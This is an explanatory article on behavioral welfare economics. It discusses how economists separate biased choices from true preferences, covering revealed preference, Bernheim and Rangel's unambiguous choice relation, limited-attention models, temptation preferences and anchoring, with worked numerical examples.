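# Separating bias from preference in behavioral welfare economics

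## What is the difference between a biased choice and a preference?

Welfare economics ranks policies by how well off they leave people. For well over half a century, economists have usually judged what is good for a person by looking at what that person chooses. If a shopper takes tea when coffee costs the same, economists conclude that tea is better for that shopper. They call a ranking inferred from choices a revealed preference. Behavioral economics, which brings psychology into the study of decisions, has made this inference harder by showing that people's choices shift with details that seem to have no bearing on anyone's good, such as the time of day or the option they get if they do nothing. Behavioral welfare economics tries to judge welfare when some choices may be mistakes.

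### Reading preferences from choices

One choice reveals little unless it fits with others. Economists' minimum requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which, ties aside, someone who picks x when y is on offer never picks y when x is on offer. Doing so is called a choice reversal. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, where the axiom holds, saying x is revealed preferred to y means only that the person takes x and not y from the pair. It requires no theory of what goes on in the person's head. If the person can also compare every pair of options, and the rankings never run in a circle (x over y, y over z, z over x), then a utility function, which gives each option a number that is higher for better-liked options, can represent the choices. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) notes that this function can then serve as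 the criterion of welfare.

Plenty of real behavior meets these conditions. In a field experiment on charitable giving, Adena, Huck and Rasul found that the behavior of at least 80% of individuals fits preferences that satisfy the axioms. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who misunderstands an option in the same way every time will also choose consistently.

Economists measure preferences in money so that they can compare gains and losses across people. A buyer's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for a good, and consumer surplus is the difference between that amount and the price. Macmillan's *Consumer Surplus and the Demand Curve*, a textbook page, gives the example of five potential buyers of a $30 book. Aleisha would pay up to $59, Brad $45 and Claudia $35. Darren and Edwina would each pay less than $30, so they don't buy it. The three buyers' surpluses are $29, $15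 and $5, for a total of $49.

If the government now adds a $10 tax that sellers pass on in full, the price rises to $40 and Claudia drops out. The surplus of the other two buyers falls to $19 and $5. Buyers lose $25 in total, while the government collects $20 on the two remaining sales. The $5 difference is the surplus on the book that Claudia no longer buys.

The demand curve ranks buyers by willingness to pay. As Rees-Jones (2024) explains in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, this calculation uses the curve both to predict who will buy at a price nobody has yet charged and to measure what the purchase is worth to them. The measurement depends on people choosing what is best for them. Suppose Claudia thinks the book is a hardback, when it is really a paperback that she would value at $25. The curve still correctly predicts that she buys at $30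 but not at $40. But at $30 she was overpaying by $5, so the tax that stopped her from buying made her better off, and the calculation wrongly counts this as a loss.

### The premises underneath

In a 2016 paper, Bernheim set out three premises that tie welfare to choice: each person is the best judge of their own well-being; coherent, stable preferences govern those judgments; and these preferences guide choices, because people try to benefit themselves when they choose.

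The premises replace a hard question with an easier one. Suppose a policy leads someone to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Philosophers could debate at length whether that is an improvement. An economist who accepts the premises asks only whether the person would have chosen the salad over the sandwich, and can answer that empirically.

Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, sort the objections from behavioral economics into two groups. In fallibility critiques, the objection to the first premise is that people do not, or cannot, reliably exercise good judgment. Bernheim thinks this objection proves less than its supporters suppose, and gives an example. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, but she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Her choice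 is poor because she is wrong about what the box contains, not because anything is wrong with her taste in fruit.

Bernheim calls Norma's taste in fruit a direct judgment because it concerns things she wants for their own sake. He calls her choice of box an indirect judgment because it concerns a means of getting those things. On this account, behavioral research has discredited many indirect judgments but no direct ones. An analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much is only disagreeing with her taste. The first premise therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is that analysts should defer to people's choices when people understand what they are choosing.

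One objection is that nearly every observable choice is indirect, so if people misunderstand all such choices, the analyst has nothing left to defer to. Bernheim accepts this logic but answers that research finds such misunderstanding only in limited areas. That is an empirical claim, and it could hold better for grocery purchases than for health insurance.

Consistency critiques challenge the other two premises. When a choice flips with a seemingly irrelevant detail, the person may have no single stable ranking, in which case the second premise fails, or may have one that the choice did not follow, in which case the third fails. The same flip is evidence for either explanation, but the two call for quite different responses. Bernheim leans towards the first, suspecting that people assemble a ranking only when they need one.

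### One lunch, two orders

Bernheim and Taubinsky illustrate the difficulty with a simple example. A worker named Norman has to order lunch for a meeting one week away. He orders a salad at 1pm, when he has just eaten, but a sandwich at 4pm, when he is hungry. The meeting and the menu are the same in both cases, so this is a choice reversal.

The example goes back to an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran with 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack to be delivered in a week, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). People ordered either straight after lunch, when they were full, or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Delivery was also promised for one of those two times, which gave four groups of 50. For late-afternoon delivery,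 44% of those who ordered when full picked fruit, against 22% of those who ordered when hungry. For delivery after lunch, the figures were 74% and 56%. Each comparison holds the delivery time fixed, so the difference of roughly one order in five comes from how people felt when they ordered, a week before they would eat the snack.

Later evidence on hunger is more mixed. *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* reports that some studies find an effect of hunger on consumers' choices, while others find a negligible effect or none. In one of the field studies in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating*, people who ordered lunch further ahead ordered fewer calories, but the time of day made no difference. This suggests that delay, rather than appetite, is the main influence on real lunch orders. Norman is therefore more useful as an example to reason with than as a prediction of what any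 particular office will order.

How an analyst should interpret Norman's two orders depends on what he cares about. If he cares only about the food, then the hour at which he orders is a frame, meaning a feature of the choice situation that can change the choice but that the analyst does not take to matter for his welfare. If he also cares about when he orders and what he is seen to order, then a salad ordered at 1pm and a salad ordered at 4pm are different goods to him. In that case his choices are consistent, and there is no frame and arguably no bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky concede that almost any behavior can in principle be explained either way, and that a good reason for choosing one explanation over the other has to come from something other than choices. For the rest of the example, suppose that Norman cares only about the food.

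### Decision utility and welfare

Economists often describe a case like this with two functions. Norman's choices maximize his decision utility, U(x, f), where x is the lunch and f is the frame. This function captures everything his choices show, including his biases. The analyst uses the welfare function, V(x), to judge how well off he is. It omits f because a frame, by definition, does not affect his welfare.

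For example, suppose that Norman has U(salad, full) = 2, U(sandwich, full) = 1, U(salad, hungry) = 1 and U(sandwich, hungry) = 2, and that the analyst settles on V(salad) = 2 and V(sandwich) = 1. Norman's choice in a frame is biased if U in that frame ranks the lunches differently from V. Only the order matters, so raising U(sandwich, hungry) from 2 to 200 would change nothing. By this V, his choice is unbiased at 1pm, when he is full, and biased at 4pm, when he is hungry. If he has one stable ranking of lunches, at least one of the two choices must be biased, because no single ranking puts both the salad and the sandwich strictly first.

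The same notation covers three patterns that economists have studied closely.

Inattention means overlooking part of what an option costs or does, and in this case the frame is how visible that part is. Rees-Jones reports that Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers react less to a sales tax added at the register, as in American stores, than to an equal change in the price on the tag.

People with present bias give extra weight to the present moment, so they plan one thing and choose another when the time comes. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) found substantial conflict between plans and later choices in two grocery-delivery programs. But *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Zeidler, 2024) found no such conflict at the level of whole meals across 3,666 choices in a college canteen.

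A default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. In a study by Handel that Rees-Jones describes, many employees of a large American firm stayed in their health plan even after another plan had become better for them whatever happened to their health.

### The circle

All of this takes V as given, and Norman's choices supply only U. So where does V come from?

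The natural answer is that a biased choice goes against Norman's true preferences, which V records. But the analyst cannot observe those preferences directly and has to infer them from the choices that are not biased. Bernheim points out that this is circular, because economists identify biased choices, or mistakes, by looking for conflicts with true preferences.

Suppose one analyst says that Norman truly prefers the salad, so ordering the sandwich was a mistake because it conflicts with that preference. The analyst's evidence for this preference is the 1pm order, which was sound because Norman was not hungry. A second analyst says instead that Norman truly prefers the sandwich and that ordering the salad was the mistake, and both accounts are consistent with everything Norman did.

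Read and van Leeuwen start from the principle that the preferences that ought to matter are those the person will have when they get the food. This principle can count against the first analyst's view, even though the idea that hunger clouds judgment seems to support it. Norman will probably be hungry when lunch arrives next week. If so, his 4pm self has the better idea of what he will want, and the salad is the order that needs explaining. V now ranks the sandwich first, while U has not changed.

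Watching what people choose when the food arrives doesn't help much either. The Amsterdam participants could choose again on the day of delivery. Depending on the group, between 62% and 82% of those who had ordered fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while at most 8% of those who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Those who switched away from fruit may have found out what they wanted, or they may have given in to a temptation they had sensibly planned to resist. The second choice is consistent with both explanations, so the analyst still has to decide which of the two choices reflects their preference.

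In other cases, we don't even have an intuition about which choice is biased. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which decisions with no immediate consequences vary with the weather at the moment of choice, and they know of no objective reason to say that rain distorts judgment and sunshine does not, or the reverse.

They ask whether the person correctly understood the available options and what each would lead to, rather than whether an objective is "true". Evidence from outside the choice can help answer that question, as looking inside the yellow box would in Norma's case. Such evidence gives the analyst a reason to drop some choices from the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that count as evidence of what is good for the person. It may not settle Norman's case, since he knows what a salad is at both hours.

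Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that nobody can infer a welfare ranking from behavior without taking a position on what people ought to care about, and that economists tend to hide this position in their technical assumptions. On this view, an analyst who ranks Norman's salad first has already decided something about what Norman should want, perhaps without noticing.

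## Can choices alone reveal which choices are mistakes?

One way to identify mistakes is to model the bias that causes them. An analyst who knows how a bias turns preferences into choices can infer the preferences from the choices. In this approach, which Bernheim and Taubinsky call behavioral revealed preference, the analyst writes down a model that contains both a preference and a bias, estimates the two together from choices, and then removes the bias to work out what the person would have chosen without it. The model with the bias gives decision utility, U, and the model without it gives the welfare function, V.

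### Betting on a coin

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) apply the method to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is "due" to land tails after a run of heads. They first use bets to measure what a person believes.

Suppose a bet on tails pays $1 with probability 0.45 if the coin lands tails, and a bet on heads pays $1 with probability 0.55 if it lands heads. Someone who thinks tails has probability p expects to win with probability 0.45p by betting on tails and 0.55(1 − p) by betting on heads. Tails is the better bet only if p is above 0.55. More generally, if the two winning probabilities are 1 − r for tails and r for heads, the person should bet on tails whenever r is below p. The analyst can therefore find p by raising r until the person switches to heads, which happens when r reaches p.

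Fiona is one of Köszegi and Rabin's imaginary bettors. Her choices imply that she puts the chance of tails at 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails in a row. The coin is fair, so the last two beliefs are wrong.

Fiona also chooses between gambles that pay x dollars if the coin lands heads and y dollars if it lands tails. After six heads, she always takes the gamble with the higher value of 0.45√x + 0.55√y. The weights match the beliefs that her bets revealed, and the square roots describe her attitude to risk. A gamble that pays $100 on tails and nothing on heads has a value of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 to her, the same as a certain $30.25, so she would turn down $30 in cash to keep it. The analyst removes the bias by changing both weights to 0.5 and keeping the square roots. The gamble's value falls to 5, the same as a certain $25, so by her own attitude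 to risk Fiona should have taken the $30.

This calculation relies on the fact that the coin is fair and on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to Fiona whichever way the coin lands. Neither comes from her choices, which reveal only the weights. Each weight is a probability multiplied by the value of money in that event. Suppose Fiona knows the coin is fair, but after a run of heads she gets 1.1 times as much satisfaction as usual from money won on tails and 0.9 times as much as usual from money won on heads. The weights are then 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 for tails and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for heads. She makes exactly the same choices, and none of them is a mistake.

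Köszegi and Rabin reasonably call such tastes "wacky". They note that the fallacy also helps explain other choices. Suppose that after six heads Fiona asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she believes in the fallacy, she is assigning blueberries to the outcome she thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries. If she just enjoys winning money when the coin breaks a streak, we can't infer from her request which berry she prefers.

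The assumption about money is less safe outside the laboratory. An investor who owns shares is poorer when the market falls, and so probably values an extra dollar more then. A bet that the market will fall could therefore reflect a greater need for money if it does, as much as a pessimistic forecast.

### Betting on one's own choices

The same technique can test what people believe about themselves. Norman, who orders a sandwich when hungry and a salad when full, could bet on which lunch he will choose and receive a small payment if he is right. Suppose he bets on the sandwich whenever he is hungry, but orders the salad if he is full by lunchtime. He then misses the payment whenever his hunger has passed by lunch. As long as he would rather have the payment attached to the dish he ends up choosing, he has mispredicted his own behavior. Köszegi and Rabin attribute this pattern to projection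 bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's tastes will change as one's circumstances do.

These bets are harder to interpret when the later choice is uncertain. Someone who watches television on three evenings out of four might still bet on exercising, because the money at stake gives them a reason to exercise. Köszegi and Rabin say they found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases.

Even after proving a misprediction, the analyst may not know which choice to respect. They give the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would choose that in advance, but who asks for them during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan that she still endorses. Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists can look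 for other predictions on which these two theories differ, as they do with any rival theories. That works only if the theories predict different choices in some situation that economists can observe.

### Bias or temptation?

Some theories predict the same choices but disagree about welfare. For example, a woman might choose candy over an apple when offered both, even though the day before she would have preferred to be offered only the apple. A natural reading is that she wants the apple and that the candy distorts her judgment when it is in front of her.

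In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a theory in which she makes no mistake. People with "temptation preferences" care about which options are available as well as which one they choose, because temptation is unpleasant. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, express the candy case as a ranking. The best outcome is eating the apple when no candy is on offer, which we can score as 3. Eating the candy when both are on offer scores 2, and eating the apple when both are on offer scores 1. She therefore takes the candy when it is on offer, but would prefer that it weren't.

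Both readings imply that removing the candy would help her. They differ when a friend talks her into the apple while the candy stays on the table. The friend saves her from a mistake if she is biased, but lowers her welfare from 2 to 1 if she has temptation preferences.

If someone choosing between an apple and candy doesn't ask for the candy to be removed, we still can't tell whether she would be better off without it. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that someone who chooses to keep both options cannot be better off with the apple alone. Kőszegi and Rabin object that a person might be happier without the candy but never ask for its removal, because asking would mean admitting weakness. A person who wrongly expects to resist the candy would not ask either. Someone who likes candy and feels no temptation also would not ask, but she would be worse off without it.

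Bernheim counts six readings of the beta-delta model, the standard model of present bias, each with different implications for welfare. In one reading, people are right to enjoy themselves now, and their mistake is planning too much because of an irrational anxiety about the future.

### Working out what people noticed

Some theorists have asked how much an analyst can infer about people's preferences from weak assumptions about how they choose. The best-developed case is limited attention, where a person chooses the best of the options they notice. Without restrictions on what people notice, the model is consistent with any choices, because the analyst can always claim that the person noticed only the option they chose.

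Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, add the restriction that if a person does not notice an option, removing it does not change what else they notice. They call attention that meets this restriction an attention filter. The restriction fits a person who is unaware of some options or who looks only at the first page of search results.

Suppose a diner picks soup from a menu of soup, pasta and curry. When offered only two dishes, she picks soup over pasta, pasta over curry, and curry over soup. No single ranking explains these choices if she notices every dish on each menu, but at least two rankings explain them if her attention is limited.

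| On the menu | She picks | Noticed, if she ranks curry over soup over pasta | Noticed, if she ranks soup over pasta over curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, curry | Soup | Soup, pasta | All three |
| Soup, pasta | Soup | Both | Both |
| Pasta, curry | Pasta | Pasta | Both |
| Soup, curry | Curry | Both | Curry |

The two rankings place curry differently, but both put soup above pasta, and the analyst can prove this from her choices. When pasta is removed from the full menu, her choice changes from soup to curry. If she had not noticed the pasta, removing it would not have changed her choice, so she must have noticed it. She chose soup anyway, so she prefers soup to pasta.

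Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the model allows an analyst to learn only those preferences that reversals of this kind reveal, either directly or by transitivity. The reversals would rule out the model if they implied that she prefers soup to pasta, pasta to curry and curry to soup, because no attention filter could account for her choices.

The analyst therefore learns only from inconsistent choices. If a diner's choices are perfectly consistent, the analyst cannot use the model to tell whether she chooses her favorite every time or notices only one dish every time. Masatlioglu and Nakajima, in *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, suggest several ways to fill such gaps, including accepting the person's choices at face value unless they contradict a preference that the reversals have already revealed.

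Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant take a more general approach in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012). They suppose that a person shows different rankings in different circumstances because some mental process distorts one underlying ranking. The analyst specifies the process and asks which underlying rankings could have produced the data. One process they consider is satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose someone reads down a wine list and takes the first acceptable bottle. If she takes whichever of two reds comes first, and never takes the white when a red is on the list, then both reds are acceptable and the white is not. We can conclude that she prefers either red to the white, but we can't tell which red she prefers.

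### When inattention depends on price

Attention also affects the money value of welfare. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025), each person considers a good only if its price is below a personal threshold. People have the same preferences and income and differ only in their thresholds. Patel gives five conditions that demand satisfies exactly when this model can explain it. One is that a free good attracts either everyone or no one, since everybody notices free goods.

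If some people pay attention at every price, the lowest price at which nobody buys reveals what the good is worth to everyone. In the consumer surplus example, the usual reading is that Claudia stops buying above $35 because the book is worth $35 to her, and the $10 tax costs the three book buyers $25 in total. On Patel's reading, the book is worth $59 to all three, because the last buyer drops out at that price, and Claudia stops at $35 because she no longer considers books that cost more. The tax then costs her $29 instead of $5, which raises the total to $49.

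The demand curve is the same in both cases. Patel proves more generally that the attention model can fit any demand data that fit a standard model in which people differ in taste and income does not affect the choice. When both models fit, the attention model implies larger losses from a price rise. Real buyers probably differ in both taste and attention, so the true loss may lie between the two figures, but we cannot tell where from demand data of this kind.

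### The case for models, and the objection

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti defend the use of such models. In their own model, people first discard whole categories of options and then choose the best remaining option. As Bernheim describes their position, economists should state a model that choices could refute, derive its implications for welfare, and rely on those implications unless the data refute the model.

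An example from Masatlioglu and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a model. A shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The store can stock four products, X, Y, Z and T, and each aisle holds two. The store puts Y and Z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and X is too bulky to share an aisle with Y. The shopper likes T best, then X, then Z, then Y. She never sees X when the store has Y, so she never buys X then, even though she prefers it to Y.

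Under the unambiguous choice relation of Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, one option ranks above another if people never choose the second when the first is available. For this shopper, the relation ranks Y above X, though she prefers X. The attention model ranks them correctly. With all four products in stock, she buys Z. When Y sells out, X moves into the first aisle and she buys X, so she must have noticed Y and preferred Z to it. When Z sells out too, T takes its place and she buys T, so she must likewise have noticed Z and preferred X to it. She therefore prefers X to Y. Bernheim and Rangel do allow for an analyst who knows that a shopper is mistaken about what is on offer, but the analyst would need a source for that knowledge.

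Bernheim objects that passing a test proves little for a model when rival models pass the same test. In a model by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, people choose their favorite from the options they can justify to themselves. Nobody can distinguish this model from a simple version of Manzini and Mariotti's using choices alone. Even if analysts agree on one model, they can still disagree about which parts of it are bias and which are preference. Suppose a diner first rules out every dish with meat and then picks the tastiest of the rest. An analyst could treat the first step as a bias that keeps her from the steak she would enjoy, or as the preference that matters most to her.

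Bernheim makes the same point about satisficing. If a person picks the most eye-catching option among those that are good enough, an analyst can swap the two labels and say that the person picks the best option among those that are eye-catching enough. The relabeled formula predicts the same choices but implies a different measure of welfare. Brain scans may not settle which interpretation is right, because they can show that two systems are at work without showing which one reflects the person's preferences.

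This objection is much weaker against the coin example than against the diner example. An analyst can check Fiona's beliefs about how often the coin lands tails, but can't check in the same way whether avoiding meat is a bias.

### When choosing is part of the experience

Choices can mislead an analyst even when people choose well. Bernheim and Taubinsky adapt an example from Köszegi and Rabin in which Norma divides a sum of money with a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she would prefer that someone else make the decision and give her all the money.

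None of her choices can reveal this wish. Suppose that, when both splits are available, Norma's utility is 5 if she shares and 3 if she keeps everything. Her utility when someone else hands her all the money could be 9 or 1, and she would behave the same way in either case, because she makes no choice in that situation. If we offered to let her pass the decision to someone who would certainly give her everything, she would decline, because she could still have shared and so would still feel guilty.

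When a planner chooses an amount of money for Norma, Norma gets the money without the experience of choosing it. She can't pick that outcome for herself, because anything she picks comes with the experience of choosing. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the non-comparability problem.

Researchers have tried to get around this problem by paying people to avoid a sharing decision and treating the payment as the cost of facing it. This assumes that avoiding the decision causes no feelings of its own. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) prove that choices cannot test an assumption of this kind, and that choice-based welfare measurement requires one. Adding further stages, such as a choice about whether to have the choice, only raises the same problem at the new stage.

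Their own solution combines choices with reports of feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner. In one of the seven games, they could take $2 and give the partner 50 cents, or take $4 and give nothing. They rated seven reactions to each option, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money, on a five-point scale. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people put on each reaction. A computer then imposed the same divisions, participants rated their reactions again, and the researchers applied the weights to the new ratings.

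Participants were better off with a given division when the computer had picked it, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. Ordinary choice data therefore overstate how much people gain from an equal division that someone else imposes. In some cases, people choose to share but would be better off if a planner gave them the larger amount. Bernheim and colleagues also found that reported happiness and satisfaction could not be used as measures of welfare, because the other reactions helped predict choices even after controlling for these two.

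The stakes were only a few dollars. People may also adjust their reported feelings to justify a choice they have just made, so the researchers checked for this by asking one group for its ratings before it chose. The method also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind, which can include pleasure at someone else's good fortune but not good fortune they never hear about. Bernheim and Taubinsky test this assumption with an example in which the government taxes Norman $100 to help flood victims. He would gladly have given the money, but he never learns of the flood and assumes that the government wasted his money. Judged by his feelings, the tax made him worse off, although it paid for something he would have chosen.

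## How far can welfare be judged without deciding which choices are mistakes?

To use a model of bias, an analyst has to decide which part of a person's behavior is the bias. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2007) presents a method that postpones this decision and sometimes avoids it. The method starts from the principle that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what someone else would choose for them. The analyst follows a person's choices between two options if those choices all agree, and leaves the options unranked if they conflict.

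Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare in terms of choice rather than any underlying objective. The analyst needs to know what a person would choose in each situation, but not why. This avoids the labeling problem, because two models that predict the same choices always lead to the same judgment about welfare.

Bernheim gives two kinds of reasons why choices should count that don't assume they reveal what people really want. One is that having what you would choose is good in itself, a view he links to libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick. The other is that consistent choice is a good sign of well-being. If someone always picks A over B, and nobody can get him to pick B without misleading, confusing or coercing him, he is probably better off with A. Bernheim admits that this presumption rests largely on introspection and is hard to check directly.

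### Menus and frames

The basic unit of the theory is the generalized choice situation, written (X, d), where X is the menu of options open to the person given the information they have, and d is the frame. Norman's two lunch orders come from the situations ({salad, sandwich}, 1pm) and ({salad, sandwich}, 4pm). The analyst then selects the welfare-relevant domain, which contains the situations whose choices will count as guidance. For now, suppose that it contains every situation.

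The analyst also has to decide which features belong to the options and which to the frame. If the hour of ordering were part of each option, Norman's choices would never conflict, but each option would appear in only one situation, and we could learn nothing from his choice in one situation about his choices in others.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish a feature of an option from a frame by asking whether the condition would change if a planner made the choice in the person's place. Suppose a planner has to give someone either a red car or a green one. Color is a feature of the car because it stays the same whoever chooses, so the planner can ask which car the person would pick. But if Norman's options are "salad that Norman chose at 1pm" and "sandwich that Norman chose at 1pm", a planner who orders for him can't supply either. The planner can only supply a salad or sandwich that the planner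 chose, and Norman has never accepted or refused one of those. To get guidance from Norman's choices, the planner has to describe the options as a salad and a sandwich, and treat the hour of ordering as a frame.

Bernheim notes that, by this test, hunger at the time of choosing is a frame but hunger at the time of eating is not. A full description of Norman's lunch would include what he gets if he arrives hungry and what he gets if he arrives full.

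A person may still care about a condition that a planner can't reproduce. Norma, for example, cares whether she divides the money herself. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts draw the line differently, since the rest of the method works wherever they draw it. If two analysts disagree about welfare, they can at least check whether it is because they drew the line in different places.

### The unambiguous choice relation

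Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is the unambiguous choice relation, P*. We write x P* y if, within the welfare-relevant domain, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the lunch menu also lists a plain boiled potato, which Norman never orders when he could have a salad or a sandwich. P* ranks the salad and the sandwich above the potato, but doesn't rank the two against each other. The planner can therefore rule out the potato without knowing how hunger affects Norman's judgment. If a person's choices are fully consistent, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

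A criterion that ran in a circle would be useless for policy, because it would find fault with every option on some menus. P* can't do this, and the proof is short. Imagine that it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and offer the person all three:

- They can't choose y, because x is available.
- They can't choose z, because y is available.
- They can't choose x, because z is available.

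So they choose nothing. But the theory assumes that people always choose something (if they may decline, "nothing" is one of the options) and that the domain includes at least one situation for every finite menu. The circle is therefore impossible, and the same argument rules out longer ones, so every finite menu has at least one option that P* does not rank below any other.

P* can still behave oddly. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, there are no frames and a person makes these choices:

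| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

She chooses b only when a is missing and c only when b is missing, so a P* b and b P* c. But she chooses c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}, so a and c are unranked, even though a is above b and b is above c. On the full menu, only a has nothing above it. On the menu {a, c}, neither option has anything above it, although she always chooses c.

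The analyst has to observe what she picks from all three options, or predict it reliably. With only her choices from the three pairs, P* would form a cycle and none of the three options would be best.

These are also the choices of the diner in the attention model, with soup as a, pasta as b and curry as c. Under that model, her choices showed only that she prefers soup to pasta. P* also ranks pasta above curry because it treats her choice of pasta over curry as a preference, whereas in the attention model she may never have noticed the curry.

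An option can pass even if the person never picks it from the menu in question. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with a shopper, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor but takes no jam when there are thirty. Taking no jam may be best for him when there are thirty, since he chooses it, or strawberry may be best and the size of the display overwhelmed him. His choices are consistent with both views, so P* does not rank strawberry against no jam. It does rank strawberry above every other flavor, because he never takes another flavor when strawberry is there.

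### Why this relation and not another?

Economists could construct many other criteria from the same choices. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks something else on the menu above what the person picked. Bernheim and Rangel defend P* by proving that it is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice in the welfare-relevant domain, meaning that it includes every ranking made by any other such criterion.

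Any criterion that makes a ranking missing from P* must overrule at least one choice. Suppose a criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. Then there is some situation in the domain where x was available and the person chose y, and the criterion overrules that choice. Like P*, a criterion that ranks nothing never overrules a choice, but it is no help to a planner.

Bernheim and Taubinsky make a slightly different case for P*. They require that a criterion have no cycles, that it rank x above y whenever people never choose y with x available, and that it never treat a choice in the domain as a mistake. Only P* meets all three requirements.

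The last requirement severely limits the welfare judgments we can make. If we count all of Norman's choices, no policy can improve on any of them. We also can't use P* to judge whether it is better to change the frame but not the options, for instance by moving his order from 4pm to 1pm. Bernheim and Rangel show that the measured welfare effect of such a change is always a range that includes zero.

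### Putting a range on welfare

When choices conflict, the method gives a range of money values instead of a single figure. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, Norman has two tickets to a college football game. The lowest price at which he would sell them varies between $50 and $60, depending on the frame. Having and using the tickets therefore makes him better off by $50 to $60.

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's valuation, can produce much wider ranges. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The researchers asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. The students knew that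 either answer might lead to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the lowest fifth would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth would pay $56. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Maniadis and co-authors later combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found that anchors had a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Coherent Arbitrariness* also compares different students, each of whom saw only one number, whereas P* requires the range for a single person. If one person's valuation of the keyboard did range from $16 to $56, P* would rank buying it at $10 above going without, and going without above buying it at $60. At $30, the two would be unranked. The person might still rank the keyboard above the trackball whatever the anchor, and a planner giving away one or the other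 needs to know only that ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel show how to value a price change in such cases. They write decision utility as U(y, z | d) = y + d·v(z), where z is the quantity of a good, y is the money left for everything else, and d is the factor by which the anchor multiplies the good's value, v(z).

Suppose that without any anchor (d = 1) a man would pay $40 a month for a first bottle of wine, $30 for a second, $20 for a third and $10 for a fourth. The price rises from $15 to $25, so he buys two bottles instead of three. He pays $10 more for each of those two bottles, which costs him $20. He also loses the surplus on the third bottle, which is 20d − 15. With no anchor that is $5, so his total loss is $25.

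Now suppose that a high number can raise all his valuations by 20% and a low number can cut them by 20%. The third bottle is then worth between $16 and $24 to him, so his surplus on it is between $1 and $9, and his total loss is between $21 and $29. If we paid him more than $29 in compensation, he would be better off than before the price rise, whichever anchor set his valuations. If we paid him less than $21, he would be worse off under every anchor. Between those amounts, whether he is better or worse off depends on the anchor.

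| Effect of the anchor | Value of the third bottle | Loss from the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% either way | $16 to $24 | $21 to $29 |
| Up to 5% either way | $19 to $21 | $24 to $26 |
| None | $20 | $25 |

As the anchor's effect shrinks, the range narrows toward the ordinary measure of his loss. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this holds generally, under mild conditions. Economists had long assumed that standard welfare analysis is roughly right when people are nearly consistent, but they couldn't check this because they had no welfare criterion for inconsistent people.

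Ariely and colleagues concluded more pessimistically from their experiments that demand curves need not reveal what consumers truly prefer. Bernheim and Rangel can accept this, since their method doesn't rely on true preferences. But they do need to know how much valuations vary across frames, which a demand curve observed under a single anchor doesn't show.

### One person as several selves

Economists often judge policies that affect many people by the Pareto criterion, under which one outcome is better than another if it is better for everyone. Some apply the criterion to a single person by imagining a different "self" in each frame. Norman's full self and his hungry self disagree about the sandwich, but both prefer it to the potato.

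Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* coincides with this criterion if every menu can occur in every frame and the choices within each frame maximize a utility function. If every self strictly prefers x to y, the person never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, the person must choose x from {x, y} in every frame, so every self strictly prefers x to y.

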